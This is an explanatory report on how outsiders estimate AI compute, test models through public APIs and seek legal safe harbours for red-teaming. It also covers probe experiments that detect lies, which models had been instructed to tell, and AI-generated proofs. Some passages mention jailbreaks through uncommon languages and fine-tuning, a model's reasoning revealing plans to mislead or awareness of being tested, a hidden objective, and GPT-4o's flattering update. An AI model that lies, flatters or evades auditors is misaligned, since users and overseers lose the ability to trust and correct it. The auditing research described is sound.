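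Permits also help in estimating the computing power of unfinished sites. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their power. Applications may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, but this is becoming less common at the largest sites, so Epoch AI compares permits with other evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

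### From company accounts to chips

To estimate a building's computing capacity from its power, Epoch AI needs to know which chips the building contains. If the company has not disclosed this, researchers assume that it installed the chips it was buying about three months earlier. They therefore also estimate how many chips each manufacturer sells and who buys them.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data explains how Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold by Nvidia, the largest seller. Nvidia reports its AI computing revenue every quarter, and it totaled $111 billion from February to October 2025. The company's comments to investors roughly indicate how much came from each generation of chips. Epoch AI divides each generation's revenue by an average price, which it estimates from news stories and analysts' reports.

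Google does not disclose how many of its own AI chips, called TPUs, it buys from the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in 2025. Based on Broadcom's comments, Epoch AI estimates that $13 billion came from custom processors, and attributes roughly $12 billion of that to Google. Epoch AI calculates the price per chip from the manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. If a chip costs $1,000 to make and the margin is 60%, Google pays $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500.

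Epoch AI expresses computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. One H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit calculations per second.

### A worked example

The Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site had 946 MW of IT power by mid-June 2026. The estimate relies heavily on a document that SpaceX filed with US regulators, which listed about 440,000 Nvidia chips in three batches. Epoch AI put the power of the servers containing these chips at about 830 MW and multiplied it by 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment.

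Someone who had only the 946 MW figure could work backwards to the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a server uses 1,833 watts for each GB200 chip and 1,944 watts for each GB300. A quarter of the chips at Colossus 2 are GB200s, so the average is about 1,916 watts, or 2,184 with the other equipment:

946,000,000 W ÷ 2,184 W ≈ 433,000 chips.

Each chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, so the site's top speed is about 2.2 × 10²¹. A training run reaches only a fraction of this speed, called its utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Public records include neither the utilisation nor the length of a run, so the middle column below uses assumed values of 35% and 90 days. The outer columns show how much the estimate could vary for a similar site whose owner had not published the number of chips.

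| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 676 MW | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |
| Power per chip, with other equipment | 2,587 W | 2,184 W | 1,916 W |
| Number of chips | 261,000 | 433,000 | 691,000 |
| Utilisation (assumed) | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Length of run (assumed) | 60 days | 90 days | 135 days |
| Total calculations | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 × 10²⁸ |

The middle figure is about 12 times the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ calculations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of in mid-2026. It is an upper limit on what the site could do in that time, not evidence that anyone has trained such a model. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and a run using half the chips would perform half the calculations in the same time.

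### How the errors combine

Epoch AI says about 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The table applies that factor in both directions, along with Epoch AI's range of 1.00 to 1.35 for the other equipment. None of the four errors is very large, but if all are in the same direction, the final estimate is too high or too low by a factor of about 3.5.

That is unlikely if the errors are independent, since some will usually cancel out. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor f, the combined factor is roughly

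exp(√(sum of (ln f)²)).

Together, the four errors in the table give an uncertainty factor of about 1.9, or a range from 3 × 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁸. More than half of this uncertainty comes from utilisation and time, so better satellite images would not reduce it much.

Mistaking the type of chip can matter more than any of these. If Colossus 2 used the same 946 MW to run H100s, it would have about 650,000 of them, rather than chips equivalent to 1.1 million. Epoch AI corrected this kind of mistake in November 2026, when it cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 (*AI data centers updates*). Its estimate of the site's power hardly changed, but it now thinks the site contains a mixture of chips, many of them less powerful than the ones it had assumed.

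### How the estimates have fared

Companies have sometimes disclosed a figure that Epoch AI had estimated, or could estimate by its usual method:

| | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper chips sold by October 2025, outside China | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by October 2025, outside China | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
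| Amazon Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |
| Cooling capacity of Google's Omaha building | 210.5 MW | 212 MW | 1% too low |

The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI already knew Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* says that fixing a bug pushed the estimate above Nvidia's disclosed figure, so researchers raised their assumed prices, which brought it back down.

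The Trainium2 estimate was a fairer test, since Epoch AI published it in January 2026, before Amazon disclosed its figure in February. Researchers had estimated the number of chips at two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held. A small error in that share greatly changes the total. In March Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure and left an account of the mistake on its website.

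Epoch AI's cooling model has been more accurate. Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity of two sites, and the model's estimates for both were almost exact. At other sites, its estimates are 77% to 118% of the best alternative estimates, though researchers had adjusted the model using some of the same data. For Colossus 2, the estimate was about 850 MW based on cooling equipment alone and about 900 MW based on the gas turbines, which are 10% and 5% below the final figure.

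The model's estimates can be badly wrong when someone misidentifies the cooling equipment. Researchers first calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They noticed the mistake because the result was unrealistic for a building of that size, so a smaller mistake would be easier to miss.

Forecasts are even less reliable, because companies change their plans. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut its forecast of computing capacity at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, by 39%.

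When no true figure is available, researchers can check an estimate against a second method. OpenAI disclosed having 1.9 GW of computing power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on rented computers gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives a figure about 30% higher.

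### How fast capacity is growing

The trends are more dependable than the figures for single sites, because an error that affects every year equally does not change the rate of growth. Epoch AI reports the growth in chip sales on its home page, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the records for single sites:

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
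| Largest computing capacity at one site, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Largest IT power at one site, since mid-2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Computation used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5 months |

Computing capacity at the largest sites has grown faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt. For the same reason, the site with the most power may not have the most computing capacity. By November 2026, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken Colossus 2 in power but had about a quarter less computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the New Carlisle site at 1,037 MW.

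Training runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five largest users of AI computing power probably accounted for less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, so they could keep growing faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share. It also warns that little information has been available about the training of closed frontier models since early 2025. Outsiders can still track the growth of data centres, but they know less and less about how much of that capacity goes into any one model.

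### What public records leave out

A satellite image of Colossus 2 would look much the same whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research (including training). That split comes from reported figures, and nobody could have worked it out from buildings or permits.

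Who uses the chips may also be secret, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from other companies. Google owns its chips but does not say how many its AI laboratory gets, so Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. To estimate Anthropic's total power, researchers relied mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put it at 1.4 GW.

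The public records used to estimate computing power do not show which algorithms a company runs, what data it uses, what its models can do or how safe they are. Two companies with identical data centres could produce very different models. The estimates are most useful for showing who could train a very large model and roughly when, which gives governments and researchers some warning.

Companies can also make the records less informative. One of Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips, but these buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so Epoch AI's cooling model does not work on them. Some local governments do not put permits online, and rules differ even more between countries. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true share could be between 30% and 79%. The most precise figures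 for Colossus 2 came from SpaceX's own filing, and a company that does not sell shares to the public may never have to publish one.

### Who produces the estimates

Few organisations do this work in public. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that SemiAnalysis, a research company, also tracks data centres by satellite but sells its results. FAS adds that Epoch AI publishes its calculations but does not explain in detail how to interpret the images. The two organisations tracking data centres sometimes disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

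Epoch AI also has commercial interests in the industry it measures. It sells research and advice, and says on its home page that leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust its work. Because it failed to tell FrontierMath's contributors about OpenAI's role, readers have good reason to want its funders and clients named beside any estimate that concerns them. But Epoch AI publishes much of its code, its assumptions and a list of its revisions, so readers who suspect that an estimate favors a client can change the assumptions and recalculate it.

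## Testing models from outside through the public interface

Public records can show how much computing power a company has, but not how its models behave. Outsiders can learn that by opening an ordinary customer account and asking a model questions, which requires no special agreement with the developer. Researchers usually use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send thousands of questions and save the answers. But the developer sets the rules and can close the account or withdraw the model before a study ends.

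### What an account allows

API customers have black-box access and sometimes slightly more. OpenAI, for example, has let them see the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens, and it lets them train some of its models further.

Researchers can also apply for free credit. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) records that OpenAI offered up to $1,000 and Anthropic offered $1,000, sometimes more. The institute found no such programme at Meta, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI or xAI, although the first three had released the weights of their best models.

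How much $1,000 can prove depends on the test. If a tester asks n questions and gets no harmful answers, the highest plausible rate of harmful answers, p, at 95% confidence comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

At one cent a question, $1,000 buys 100,000 questions, and if the model failed none of them, that would put its failure rate below 0.003%. If each test is a long task that costs $10, the same money buys 100 attempts, and no failures would put the rate below 3%. Both limits apply only to the kind of question the tester asked, so a model that never fails in 100,000 attempts at one kind of jailbreak may fail on the first attempt at another.

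The companies' usual rules also apply to free credit, and these rules forbid much of what safety researchers want to do. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards. A company could sue anyone who broke these terms or close their account, often without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

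OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have all suspended accounts during public-interest research, according to Longpre and colleagues, who withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the case they describe, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and Midjourney makes it difficult to open a new account by blocking credit cards and email addresses. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

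Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over bypassing technical protections. It is unclear how either law applies to somebody who tricks a chatbot. But when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged in its motion to dismiss that the newspaper's research amounted to hacking.

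Longpre and colleagues say that fear of these penalties leads researchers to delay studies, choose milder topics or share results only with friends. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, and one of them is the artist Midjourney suspended. They also acknowledge that enforcement of OpenAI's rules was often lax. Much research went ahead anyway. For example, outsiders found that they could get around safeguards by writing in less common languages, or remove them through a company's own fine-tuning service. Nobody has measured how many other studies the rules prevented.

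### Models that change or disappear

To repeat a study, researchers need the same model, and only the developer can supply it. The developer may retire the model or update it without changing its name. In 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o overly flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so nobody outside the company can now repeat tests run on that version.

A company can also change the software around a model. When a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model, from a separate filter that checks questions, or from the website, and Longpre and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot tell which. If a jailbreak stops working, the developer may have made the model safer or only blocked one phrase.

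Companies could keep old versions available to researchers, or at least announce when they will retire them. But running old models costs money and lets attackers keep exploiting their flaws. Open weights avoid the problem, because a downloaded copy of OLMo stays the same for as long as anyone keeps it.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws, and it would waive any terms that forbade their research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or looking at their data, and keep details of the flaws confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

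How well a company's policy protects researchers depends largely on who decides whether they acted in good faith. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta already protected some security research, such as looking for ways to break into accounts, but kept "sole discretion" to judge the researcher's motives. Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to defend their conduct in court or before an independent reviewer.

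Criminals might pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on conduct, so anyone who misused a model would lose it. That works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account bans, because a company cannot take back dangerous instructions that its model has already given. Among other solutions, they propose that universities and non-profits approve researchers in advance and accept responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who use Meta's social media data. But a company might accept approval from only a few friendly institutions.

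*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of more kinds of flaw, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected.

### What companies have adopted

OpenAI was the first developer to respond to the 2024 proposal. After reading a draft, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic work on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea that March. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by several of the same researchers, reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, although many had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

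In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs schemes that pay people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue researchers, grants them limited exemptions from its terms, and supports them if others take legal action against them. This comes close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but does not name any company that had adopted the standard.

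OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control over outside research at the time, according to *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI chose the members of its testing network and decided what work to commission from them, in some cases as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asked researchers to notify it before revealing a vulnerability, but said it supported their right to publish and only wanted to coordinate the timing.

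In March OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of serious misuse and safety risks even if they are not security flaws. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* notes that the bounty excludes general jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language. Researchers have to apply to join OpenAI's separate private programmes for some dangers, including biological ones. The public bounty gives outsiders a reason to report harmful behaviour, but OpenAI decides which behaviour it covers.

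Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills from seven American states, including four that had become law by August. The bills don't make researchers liable for anything, but they also contain no safe harbour for good-faith security research. Disclose.io worries that developers with a new duty to prevent cyberattacks will refuse more requests from legitimate testers, though it labels this an inference. Connecticut's law reduces the problem by defining a cyberattack as unauthorised access, which excludes tests approved by the system's owner.

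Evaluators have begun to write their own rules for reporting flaws. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers early warning of serious security problems, including jailbreaks that work on almost any request. It treats most other bad model behaviour separately, because it often has no agreed definition or simple technical fix. Clearer rules help researchers act responsibly, but only developers can promise not to close researchers' accounts.

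### Hidden reasoning and distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, works best when those outputs include the reasoning. The second model learns very little from the answer to a maths problem unless it also gets the working, which shows how to reach that answer. Ai2 used this method openly when it trained OLMo 3 on answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two models whose reasoning anyone can read.

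Developers of closed models do not want competitors to do the same, so they have a strong reason to hide the chain of thought or show only a summary. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers answers that reveal "proprietary information related to reasoning", so a researcher who gets a model to reveal its reasoning may earn a reward.

Hiding a model's reasoning is only a partial defence, since competitors can still train on its final answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people can use an ordinary API to distil a model, extract some of its training data or work out features of its design. Companies therefore have reasons to limit even black-box access.

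Safety researchers lose useful evidence when companies hide a model's reasoning, which may show that the model planned to mislead a user or recognised that it was being tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a European code of practice whose signatories agree to give qualified evaluators adequate access, which can include chains of thought and activations. The code includes no similar commitment to the public.

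Measures against copying can also distort tests. An evaluator who sends thousands of similar questions may look like a competitor collecting training data. Under the policy that Konwinski criticised, an evaluator whom Anthropic wrongly suspected of training a rival model could have published results for a weaker model than other customers were using. Anthropic has since reversed that policy, but outsiders would struggle to detect a similar one.

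Evaluators also want to keep their test questions secret from developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini without showing Google the questions and without receiving the model's weights. The trial used special hardware to check which software was running, but part of the process still relied on trusting Google. Because the trial required Google's cooperation, this approach would not help a researcher with an ordinary account.

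### Models that only some people can use

Outsiders cannot test a model until the developer lets them use it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, to a handful of partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of safety concerns. OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. A limited release can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get the same tool, but in the meantime other researchers have to rely on what the developer and its partners publish.

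On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anyone testing either model had to stop for at least 18 days.

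On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default" (quoted by the consultancy RANE, 2026). Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, warned against moving away from policies that favoured innovation. On 8 July the administration agreed to a broad release. OpenAI described the limits as a government request, but the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic.

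Later that month CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak required government approval. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a copy of the CNBC report. CNBC relied on two anonymous sources, so the extent of the government's control is uncertain, but OpenAI's statements show that the government had influenced at least one release.

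Outsiders also could not see the government's rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly commented on a draft framework for testing frontier models in July, and a White House official said it was consulting many more companies. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read it while most open-source developers had not. The government's involvement therefore gave the largest companies another advantage over their smaller competitors, who knew less about how it would judge a model.

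### How far data and computing power can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tested whether more questions or more computing power could make up for limited access to a model's internals.

The researchers simulated an auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to judge a model from the information it receives. At first the probe received only the model's final output. The researchers then added the model's numerical score or word probabilities, followed by its layers, the series of internal steps that compute the answer. They added the layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. They also varied the number of questions and the size of the probe, which represented the auditor's computing power.

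| | Fairness gaps | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 open-weight language models |
| Probe's task | Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | Spot answers that came from a different question | Spot lies |
| Number of questions | 4–100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | 100–3,000 for each model |
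| Weights in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Goyal and colleagues ran each combination 64 times with different random choices. Some of their charts show only the run that did best on the test data, which makes the probes look slightly better than they are. Publishing only the best of several model versions on Arena inflates results in the same way.

The classifiers in the first test gave yes-or-no answers, and the probe had to estimate

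gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|.

If a model approves loans for 60% of one group and 45% of another, its gap is 0.15. Asking more questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 weights. Using a larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Access to a model's internals helped so little because the gap depends entirely on the model's outputs, which black-box auditors can already see. These auditors mainly need a larger sample. If an auditor compares the two groups' averages on n questions split equally between them, the standard error is at most about 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four questions and 0.1 for 100.

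In the second test, a dishonest developer answered some questions with the model's response to a similar question. The researchers chose one for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence, which made the fake hard to spot. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

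Probes that saw only the model's outputs stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or how many questions they had, because a "yes" doesn't show which question produced it. On average, the model's numerical score added 0.08, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the question added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69, although this includes probes with very little data. More questions helped up to about 100 per model.

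The third test used models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba with 24 to 72 billion weights. The model was instructed either to be truthful or to deceive, and a user then asked whether a statement was true. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model normally got that statement right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

| What the probe had | AUROC | Lies caught if it wrongly flags 1% of honest replies |
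|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts, no internal layers | About 0.73 | 7% |
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 | 30% |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 | 72% |
| 3,000 transcripts, all layers tested, new kinds of lie | 0.67 | 4% |

The last column is a rough conversion rather than a result from the experiment. It assumes that the probe's scores for lies and honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width.

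On average, probes given one internal layer and 100 transcripts scored slightly higher than probes given 3,000 transcripts and no internals. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, and with 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. But results varied considerably by model. From the text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, for which more data could make up for the missing layers. An auditor may therefore need internal access for some models but not others.

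Scores fell sharply when the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as pretending not to know the answer when someone with harmful intentions asks a question. On one kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Adding more training examples usually made the results slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise signs that a model had been told to lie. Auditors would face the same difficulty, because they cannot collect examples of every kind of lie a model might tell.

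### Whether black-box access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need to see inside a model to attack it more effectively, study how it works and fine-tune it. The new experiment supports this claim for manipulated answers and partly for lies. For fairness gaps, though, an auditor without internal access could do nearly as well by asking the model more questions.

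The experiment did not test the strongest part of their argument, because none of the probes could retrain a model to reveal a hidden dangerous ability or search its training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with the weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only an API did not. They also cite a study in which lie detectors with access to a model's internals did only slightly better than those without.

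The results may not apply to frontier models. The classifiers in the first two tests received only five numbers as input, the lies came from a benchmark, and all the audits were simulated. The researchers could also check every answer against the truth, which a real auditor often cannot do. But a better method might achieve more with the same access, so the scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could do.

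Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate over all three resources. A company that refuses to reveal internals could offer more free queries instead. That trade would work well for measuring bias, and a few thousand queries would probably reveal much less than a competitor needs to copy a model. But no number of queries would be enough to detect false answers from the developer.

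*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, partly because it shows how a model behaves in practice. The test of manipulated answers, which Cen also worked on, shows how a dishonest developer could defeat such an audit, but the developer would have to know which questions came from the auditor. A researcher with an ordinary account can look like any other customer, but can easily lose that advantage by applying for free credit or an exemption from the rules.

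## Scientific results from models that outsiders cannot use

Outsiders could not even query several of the models that Anthropic and OpenAI used to make scientific discoveries in 2026. They could still check some of the results, because a proof's correctness does not depend on who wrote it. Repeating the work is harder because it requires the same model, the same instructions and a record of how people helped.

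### Proofs that anyone can check

Outsiders can check some results with almost no trust in the laboratory that produced them. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July and announced it on social media. The conjecture held that a function built from polynomials can be reversed if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Alpöge's function has a determinant of −2 everywhere, but it turns both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) into (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot be reversed. Anyone can confirm this with a free online calculator, and other mathematicians were explaining the result within a day.

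On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by a model it had not released. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a list of rules, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It is easy to check whether all the rules can hold at once, by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. The conjecture states, roughly, that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which almost all the rules can hold from games in which almost none can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. It follows that for many practical problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is NP-hard too.

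OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Every definition and step is written as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. Anyone can run the check without using OpenAI's model or trusting OpenAI.

A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement asks the same question as the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs. If the statement contained an impossible assumption, for example, Lean would accept a meaningless proof of it. But comparing statements is much less work than reading proofs. Another paper in the October release takes 199 pages to prove a new limit on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely tied to the spacing of prime numbers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports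 that the formal statement of this result takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard library.

Four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and it warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

Lean can verify a proof without helping anyone understand it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Some citations were irrelevant, and she had to ask a model to piece together claims scattered across the paper. But she also thought the proof contained a completely new construction that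 mathematicians could learn a lot from.

### What a correct proof leaves out

Readers cannot tell from a proof how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much the work cost, or how much people helped. When OpenAI published ten proofs in August, it said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

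In October, OpenAI disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on about 9% of them. By OpenAI's count, 63% of those results were full solutions, which means the model fully solved about 6% of the problems. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, so the rate may depend heavily on which problems the company chooses.

In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company adds that the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues value that very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the true cost of each result was about

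$100 to $1,000 × 4,000 ÷ 372 ≈ $1,100 to $10,800.

The whole project would then have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Some results, including the one on the zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost much more. Many research funders could afford a few million dollars, but they could not buy access to an unreleased model.

OpenAI also said that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Outsiders have seen only ten of the prompts and cannot run them to test this claim.

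A week before the release, an independent group of nine mathematicians had set out what AI companies should publish. OpenAI had approached some of them about forming an advisory board, but they chose to set up their own unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Their advice drew on more than 600 replies from other mathematicians. OpenAI followed part of it:

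| Recommendation in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) | What OpenAI released in October |
|---|---|
| Prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Both, for ten results |
| The time taken and estimated cost | Estimates of computing power |
| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Statistics on the problems it attempted |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete proofs for 42% of results, with more promised |
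| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own page on GitHub, while it looks for alternatives |
| Support for the work of understanding the proofs | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

### Results that need expert judgement

On 30 November Anthropic published several papers on lattice cryptography, for which it also used unreleased models. Lattice cryptography hides a secret in a grid with many dimensions, which is easy to navigate with the right key and very hard without it. Two American standards designed to resist quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, whose algebraic patterns make them more efficient. Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that exploits those patterns.

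The papers' proofs are machine-checked in Lean, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). But this check does not show whether a correct theorem endangers anyone's data. If n is the size of each structured part of the lattice, the amount of computation the new attack needs grows roughly like n^(log n), which is far slower than exponential growth. Leaving out constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies n^(log₂ n) by about 131,000, but multiplies 2ⁿ by 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number.

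Those constants are enormous. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, estimated that even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) adds that both standards increase security by adding parts while keeping n at 256, so the slow growth in n does not apply directly.

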